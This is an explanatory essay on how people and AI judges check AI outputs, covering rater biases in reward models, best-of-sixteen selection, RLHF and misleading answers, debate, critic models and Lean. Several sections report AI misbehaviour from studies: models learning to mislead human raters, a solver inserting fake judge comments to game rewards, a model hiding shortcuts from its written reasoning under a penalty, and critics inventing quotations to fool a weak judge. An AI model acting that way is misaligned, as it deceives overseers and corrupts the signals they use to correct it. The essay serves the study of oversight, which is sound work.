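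Tests of AI tools that look only for errors more closely resemble the seeded-error experiments. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers with 91 known errors that had led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were on the list. Later that year, in *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%).

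Those percentages measure different things. Son and colleagues counted any reported error that was not on their list as a false alarm, even if it was real, while Bianchi and colleagues did not measure how many errors their tool missed. They also limited the tool to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as those in formulas, calculations and tables, and most of those it found were minor. Such a tool can find no errors in a paper's arithmetic and still miss that the experiment cannot support the conclusion. Both results are about a year old or more, and current models are considerably stronger.

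### Judging the plan before the results

In a *registered report*, authors submit their question, method and analysis plan for review before they have any results, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check that the authors did so and that the conclusions fit the data. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013.

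At the first stage, reviewers cannot be swayed by an exciting result, so they mostly judge whether the study could answer its question. At the second stage, they can compare the analysis with the plan, which reviewers of an ordinary manuscript cannot do. An author who tried ten analyses and reported only one that was not in the plan would have to explain why.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap probably comes from journals and authors no longer hiding failed predictions. Researchers may also choose registered reports to test riskier hypotheses or to repeat studies they already doubt.

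Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The researchers rated the registered reports clearly higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and about the same for novelty and creativity. But authors chose which format to use, and careful authors may be more likely to choose registered reports.

Neither study planted errors, so it is unknown whether reviewers miss fewer of them when they judge a plan. The format also suits exploratory work less well than studies that test a prediction, because exploratory researchers do not yet know what to look for. Confirming that the authors followed their plan does not confirm that the data are real or the code is correct. Researchers who tried to recompute the main results of 62 registered reports in psychology found both data and code for only 36, and succeeded with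 21.

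## Raters whose preferences train reward models

A rater who compares two AI answers can affect far more than a peer reviewer, whose recommendation affects one paper, because developers use the rater's labels to train a reward model. Raters usually need to judge whether an answer is correct and does what the user asked, but they can see much sooner that it is long, confident and full of references.

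### From a click to a score

Suppose someone asks an AI model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives a figure in two sentences and cites a food-safety page that supports it. Answer B gives a different figure in five paragraphs and cites six pages, four of which have nothing to do with rice. The rater skims both and picks B. The developer's data now include a preference label that records B as chosen and A as rejected. The label gives no reason for the choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater opened any of the six pages.

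Developers commonly train reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If *d* is the reward model's score for B minus its score for A, then

chance that a rater prefers B = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If B leads by one point, its chance rises to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

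Reward models are usually trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the rater's choice, as Wu describes in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). This training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, with the strongest push when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

| Scores before the rater picks B | Predicted chance of B | Penalty | Relative strength of the push |
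|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by half a point | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Level | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| B leads by two points | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Training raises B's score by changing the model's internal settings, which also raises the scores of other answers that resemble B. After a single label, the resemblance could be in anything that distinguishes B from A, including its length, tone and figure for the rice. Over many thousands of labels, features that regularly distinguish winning answers from losing ones gain weight. A reward model that reads only an answer's text can learn to count the references but can't open them to check whether they support the answer's claims.

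The formula also uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a label shows that a rater thought B was better than A, but not whether B was good. A rater who picks the neater of two wrong answers produces the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two correct answers.

### Citations that support nothing

The rice example is invented, but Miroyan, Wu and colleagues found a similar preference in real votes (*Search Arena*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). For seven weeks in spring 2025, they ran a website where people asked questions, read answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes.

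The researchers then added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model. Each coefficient measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. The last column of the table converts the coefficient into the chance that an answer with one more unit of the feature, on the study's normalised scale, would win an otherwise even contest.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
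| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues reported no significant effect for citations to pages that contradicted the answer, though they plotted this estimate without printing its value. Contradictions may have been too rare to measure well, so the result doesn't show that users didn't care about them.

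The support figures come from a sample of 780 English conversations, about 100 for each of eight kinds of request. The researchers downloaded more than 20,000 web pages that the answers cited. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and labelled the page cited for each one as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Human experts checked some of the labels. If the model often confused supporting and irrelevant pages, the two coefficients would look more alike than they should. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were loosely related to the claim, so a quick reader could easily have taken them for support.

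The result is a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been more thorough, and some users may like having extra links to follow. Citations were not decisive, since the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did well in the votes while citing fewer sources than comparable models. But an experiment on trust in AI answers suggests that citations have an effect of their own. People trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and trusted them less after checking the citations.

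Votes like these can be used to train models. For example, Miroyan and colleagues report that the training of Olmo 3, an open model, used their data.

Arena, which ranks AI models by such votes, has since used AI search agents to check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers. Models that users preferred were only slightly more accurate on average. In ordinary chat, an answer contained about five claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the real share lower, but a user who votes after a quick read could still miss many errors.

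Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25% and votes a weight of 75%. In each pair of answers, the one whose claims are more likely to be true wins on accuracy. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. A model could therefore do well on accuracy by saying very little, and the ranking relies on the votes to penalise that.

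### Confident wording and missed errors

Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in paid raters who were asked directly about errors. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters mark which of ten kinds of error each answer contained, and another group score its overall quality from 1 to 5. The answers came from models that are now long out of date. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstating something in the user's request lowered it much less.

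The researchers then added hidden instructions that made the models write either assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, though they acknowledged that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. The paid raters missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The paid raters also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

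Asking raters about facts separately from quality did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different question. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first, which then influences their answers to the specific questions. This resembles the attribute substitution that Kahneman and Frederick described.

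Longer answers have a similar appeal. In Search Arena, length had a larger coefficient than citations did, although its effect was less than half as large when users wanted a single fact. Layout may also affect preferences. For tasks such as rewriting or summarising a text, users leaned towards a model without web search, which used more lists and headings, but this preference could have been due to chance.

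### Choices that raters do not recognise

A developer might ask raters to explain their choices, hoping to learn which ones were based on careful reading. Wu tested how reliable such explanations are. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it. For each person, Wu switched the answers on four of these pages, showing the rejected answer labeled as the person's choice. In 91% of the 200 switches, the person justified the rejected answer without objecting.

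One question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The switched answer wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The participants made their choices before Wu switched anything, and the page didn't show the other answer for comparison. Wu also counted a switch as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it. Some participants probably noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the switches and some justifications fitted the answer the participant had originally picked.

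The experiment casts doubt on written reasons as a safeguard. The justifications for switched answers were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a manager reading them would probably not have been able to tell which raters had compared the answers carefully. The choices themselves may also have been unstable, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

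Replacing human raters with AI judges brings different problems. Wu had 15 AI models compare answers, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost always corrected this false claim. But when Wu correctly stated which answer a model had chosen and urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched more than 90% of the time. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

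### Keeping the best of sixteen answers

A small bias in each label can have a large effect once a developer uses the reward model to choose between many answers. Suppose that raters respond mostly to polish, so that

reward = 0.8 × polish + 0.2 × correctness.

Both qualities follow a bell curve and are *standardised*, meaning each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. For each question, a model writes 16 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

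Start with the case where polish and correctness are unrelated. The calculation has three steps.

1. The reward has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.82.
2. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. This is how far the winning answer's reward stands out.
3. Each quality rises by 1.77 times its correlation with the reward. For polish the correlation is 0.8/0.82, or 0.97, which gives a rise of 1.71. For correctness it is 0.2/0.82, or 0.24, which gives a rise of 0.43.

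The developer gets answers that are slightly more correct and much more polished. This may not hold if correctness and polish are related, depending on how they are related.

| Correlation between polish and correctness | Change in reward | Change in polish | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.62 | +1.73 | +1.16 |
| 0 | +1.46 | +1.71 | +0.43 |
| −0.25 | +1.37 | +1.71 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +1.27 | +1.71 | −0.49 |

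With a correlation of −0.5, keeping the answer with the highest reward out of 16 lowers correctness by about half a standard deviation, even though the reward gives credit for correctness. The reward rises substantially in every row, so a developer who watches only the reward would not notice the loss. Choosing from 64 answers instead of 16 increases the loss to about 0.65 standard deviations.

Raters' preferences may correlate negatively with accuracy where accuracy requires hedging. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors, but raters liked them least. In Arena's figures, the models that users preferred were also slightly more accurate. But Arena compared models with each other, whereas a reward model usually scores competing answers to the same question. Within a single question, the correlation could be quite different, and it can vary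 with the kind of question.

Wu tested this selection in practice with reward models trained on labels that Wu had partly reversed on purpose. For each of 200 requests, each model chose from up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, which leaves no information in them, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the reward model's scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from. Smaller amounts of damage were hard to detect with the usual test, which measures how often a reward model agrees with held-out labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered agreement by only 0.9 percentage points.

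### Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

RLHF applies this kind of pressure throughout training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. People judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

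After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which corresponds to *m* in the patch example.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
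| Questions, reward model trained on general preference labels | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues first watched how people checked code. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests they had. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed every test the person wrote. The wrong programs also became harder to read, which led people to rely even more on their tests. People checked at least as carefully after RLHF, spending slightly longer on each program and writing slightly more tests.

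Researchers who later examined the code argued that bugs could explain much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), but during RLHF the code cut them to 482. What remained was usually not enough to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could not check an argument against it and could only score how convincing it sounded. When the researchers repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

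The critics then reran one of the three experiments, using general preference labels. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell during training as it had originally. The missing text was therefore probably not the only cause of the original decline.

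Wen replied that training systems often cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model was a deliberate way to imitate people who have no time to read it. The paper had mentioned neither choice and had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF, a claim the critique seriously weakens. But the critics did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the programming experiment. In that experiment, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics would have been somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

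The evidence still supports the narrower finding that, when the reward came from a check that could not detect wrong answers, training produced wrong answers that people were more likely to accept. The critics agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Developers can try to reduce that incentive by redesigning the labelling task or by using debates and AI critiques to help raters, but many have instead tried to correct the reward model after raters have finished.

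### When correcting one bias strengthens another

The simplest correction for a reward model that favours long answers is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can lead training to favour another feature that raters like instead. The term "reward bias substitution" describes what training favours, not what a checker believes.

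Suppose we extend the selection example so that reward = 0.4 × length + 0.4 × confidence + 0.2 × correctness, with all three unrelated. Keeping the best of 16 answers raises length and confidence by 1.18 standard deviations each and correctness by 0.59. If the developer removes length from the formula, correctness rises by 0.79 instead of 0.59, but confidence rises by 1.58 instead of 1.18. If confident answers also tend to be wrong, removing length may do more harm than good.

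Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a standard form of RLHF. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four models at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
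| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models also became more confident and less accurate, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. RLHF without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have called the correction a success. The models probably became more confident because hedging makes answers longer. Accuracy may have fallen simply because a small model answers worse under pressure to be brief. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

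Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction that adjusts scores for length. Across a whole set of test answers, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four best reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. The bias among answers to the same question is the one that matters, because those are the answers that selection and training compare.

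A developer normally tests a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that better tests of this kind cannot solve the problem. They constructed four cases in which every result on the fixed set is identical, even for a tester who knows the true quality of each answer. In one case the correction works cleanly, in another it works but strengthens a different bias, and in the other two it does harm, either by shifting the pressure or by overcorrecting. The cases differ only in the model that the developer starts from. The reward model's effect depends on the answers that starting model learns to write, which the fixed set does not contain.

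The researchers therefore propose that anyone who claims to have removed a bias should do the following:

1. Use the corrected reward model to select answers or to run a short period of training, and examine the answers that result.
2. Measure whether their true quality has improved.
3. Measure other features that could have absorbed the pressure, including at least length, confidence and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
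4. Report whether the correction has changed the scale of the scores, because larger gaps between scores make training push harder.
5. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

None of the 30 published corrections in the survey came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked cleanly. Twelve came with reports of better quality after selection or training, but without enough measurements of the other features.

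The second step is the hardest because developers use reward models mainly for requests that, unlike trivia questions, have no answer key. If they measure quality by asking more raters, they bring back the biases they set out to correct. The third step is more practical, since a sudden rise in confidence is easy to measure and gives developers a reason to look more closely.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

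Google saw pressure shift in a similar way when a penalty applied to a model's written reasoning. AI models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that returns the answers a test expects. Many models write out their reasoning first and often mention the shortcut there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts could affect this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

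Over the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

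In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This suggests that the penalty caused mentions to fall in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this example to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts help whoever is checking the work, and penalising those mentions makes the model less likely to disclose later shortcuts.

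## Judges who are given verified quotations, debates or AI critiques

Judges often rate an answer by its surface features because checking its sources takes too long. Researchers have tried to help them by marking which quotations are genuine, having a second AI model argue the other side, or supplying a critique. This help can direct judges to evidence about the claim that matters, but it can also give them something else that is easy to check instead.

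### What a verified quotation settles

Much of the research on debate uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts such as science-fiction stories. Usually, two debaters who can read the story argue for different answers before a judge who can't. The judge stands in for a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. Software marks a debater's quotation as verified if it matches the story's text exactly.

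Suppose the question is whether Captain Mara inspected the airlock before launch. The story reads, "'I checked the seals myself,' Mara told the crew. She had not been near the airlock all day." The debater arguing that she did inspect it quotes only the first sentence, and the software correctly marks the quotation as verified.

The mark is a good check against invention, since a debater could otherwise make up a scene in which the engineer watches Mara test the seals. But the quotation would pass whether or not Mara had inspected the airlock, so the mark doesn't help the judge tell whether the answer is right. A judge who takes it to mean that the story supports the answer has substituted a check of the quotation for a check of the answer.

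The judge must rely on the other debater for the missing context. If that debater quotes the second sentence, the judge can easily see who is right. If they instead quote a line about Mara looking nervous at launch, the judge has two verified quotations and may well choose the wrong answer.

### When debate helped judges

The first experiments with debate found no benefit to judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Reading these arguments did not help judges, who had not read the full text, choose between the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without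 the arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with a text hidden from the judge. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With AI experts, they were right 78% and 80% of the time, too close to tell apart. The AI debaters' arguments contained less than half as much quotation as the human debaters' did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

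Stronger AI debaters changed the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

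Keeping the most persuasive of 16 drafts is similar to selecting answers with a reward model, which can favour polish over correctness. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, where persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent.

Much of the help judges got seems to have come from quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges did best when they saw only quotations and worst when they saw only arguments, because free prose made wrong answers easier to defend. Some AI judges also believed unverified quotations despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

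The researchers read every transcript that had led a human judge to a wrong verdict. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge could not get the adviser to reveal evidence against its answer. The advisers often quoted passages that seemed to support their answers and avoided the ones that proved them wrong, as the debater did with Mara's boast. The researchers did not separately count how often judges accepted a genuine quotation taken out of context.

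Part of debate's advantage comes from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) included a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. On easy questions, judge accuracy was 73.5% with one adviser, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Letting the two sides answer each other added 0.3 percentage points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

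The newest human experiment used neither hidden text nor quotation checks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

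AI judges in the same study gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate has a more ambitious form, in which the judge checks only one small part of a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large code change:

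1. One AI writes the change, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first traces the function step by step to defend it.
3. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code).
4. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version.
5. The human judge looks up the version number.

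A judge can settle a dispute between two AIs about a code change without reading the change, but only if the second AI can find the faulty step in the first one's argument. In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported that in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

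Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and testing any step takes an expert a week. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step to challenge. A debater who picks a step at random will find the false one in one debate out of 1,000 on average. In the other 999, the judge correctly confirms a true step and accepts a false conclusion. Judges can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but few arguments about code or policy are written that way.

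Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the second debater's task. The first debater, called the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones. The second, called the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of looking for the flaw. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins.

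In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being true, which allows for one false step in 1,000. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is cannot, on average, gain by disputing any of those probabilities. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can always find such probabilities with not much more computation than the prover uses.

The drawback is that the estimator could answer a sound argument of 1,000 steps in the same way, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% is enough to put the conclusion in doubt. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of the whole. A programmer might achieve this with many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them matters little. If the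 prover cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the method rejects the claim. The researchers accept this because rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one.

The proof also assumes that the claim can be broken down into pieces people can judge, that they judge those pieces correctly, and that both AIs play the game well. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The proof does not establish how often real arguments are stable.

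### Checking compared with simply deferring

In most debate experiments, the single adviser is wrong half the time by design, so a judge gains nothing by trusting it. Real AI systems are usually right, and people know that. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared people's scores with what they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. The AI answered three of the four correctly. People started at 55% correct and reached 71% after questioning the AI, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. That group reached 73% and the other 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments seemed to help when the AI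 was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, reading an answer from GPT-4 and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look up. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, while deferring to GPT-4 would again have scored 75%. Ten other people who researched the questions without any AI answer also averaged 73%, and the best two outscored all 106 freelancers.

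Doing research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. This could have happened with a question about which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed only in one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The AI's list of suggested questions began with those two words, but it also included checking that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both sentences opened the same way, so confirming this could not show which translation was better. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

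The same researchers reanalysed data from Anthropic's 2022 demonstration that people can benefit from an unreliable assistant. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many may have simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant.

With that rule, the pair can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, even if nobody checks anything. If a person knows 20% of the answers and uses the AI's answers for the rest, 75% of which are right, the pair scores 20% + 80% × 75%, or 80%. The advantage disappears once the AI also correctly answers every question the person knows. The reanalysis is not conclusive, since people may have sent more messages about harder questions. It also doesn't explain the similar gain on reading-comprehension questions in the original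 study.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of help make people better fact-checkers. They built an AI system that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the system was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time.

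The researchers focused on those 280 sentences, where people had the most to add, and gave different groups of raters different parts of the system's output. The table compares six of the nine kinds of help against a baseline of no help.

| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Rater accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
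| Search results and selected quotations | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| Verdict and confidence score | Rose | Fell |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| All of these and the confidence score | Rose to 84% | Fell |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the selected quotations clearly improved accuracy overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but also led them to accept its mistakes. A wrong verdict on its own did not significantly lower accuracy, so the over-reliance seems to come from pairing a verdict with reasons or a confidence score that make it more convincing. The opposing cases did not cause over-reliance, but raters may have ignored them.

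As in the reading experiments, the quotations in this system were guaranteed to match their source. A notice told raters this and warned that the evidence "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". Every group that saw quotations received such warnings, including the groups that relied too much on the AI.

Jain and colleagues then combined AI and human checking, using the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and raters' votes when it was not. The combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because the second group could include people from the earlier experiments. In a later round, the combination was right 90.3% of the time with more experienced raters who had no help. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference to these raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's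 full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

### Critics that judges check and critics they believe

A critic model looks for faults in another model's work. Its critique can point the judge to a line to inspect, as selected evidence does, or it can act as a verdict that the judge accepts without checking. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. In that study, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

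In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic clearly improved the judge's decisions compared with giving it only the solver's defence, and the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted (*m* in the patch example) fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

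The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In one pair where the critic did not help, the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique.

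Training a model on a judge's scores can teach it to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that set its reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic was also trained, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then stayed near its peak.

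The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. The matching software from the reading experiments could catch invented quotations from the solution, but not false claims about what a real line implies. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge, although the solver's replies also began to rely on capital letters and accusations against the critic.

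## Mathematicians who let a computer check the proof and read the statement themselves

A confident false accusation can mislead a judge weighing a critique, but it can't get past a program that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in *Lean*, a programming language built for such checking. Among the cases here, this easy check comes closest to settling what matters, whether the theorem is true. People still have to read the theorem's statement to make sure it means what they intended.

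### What Lean checks

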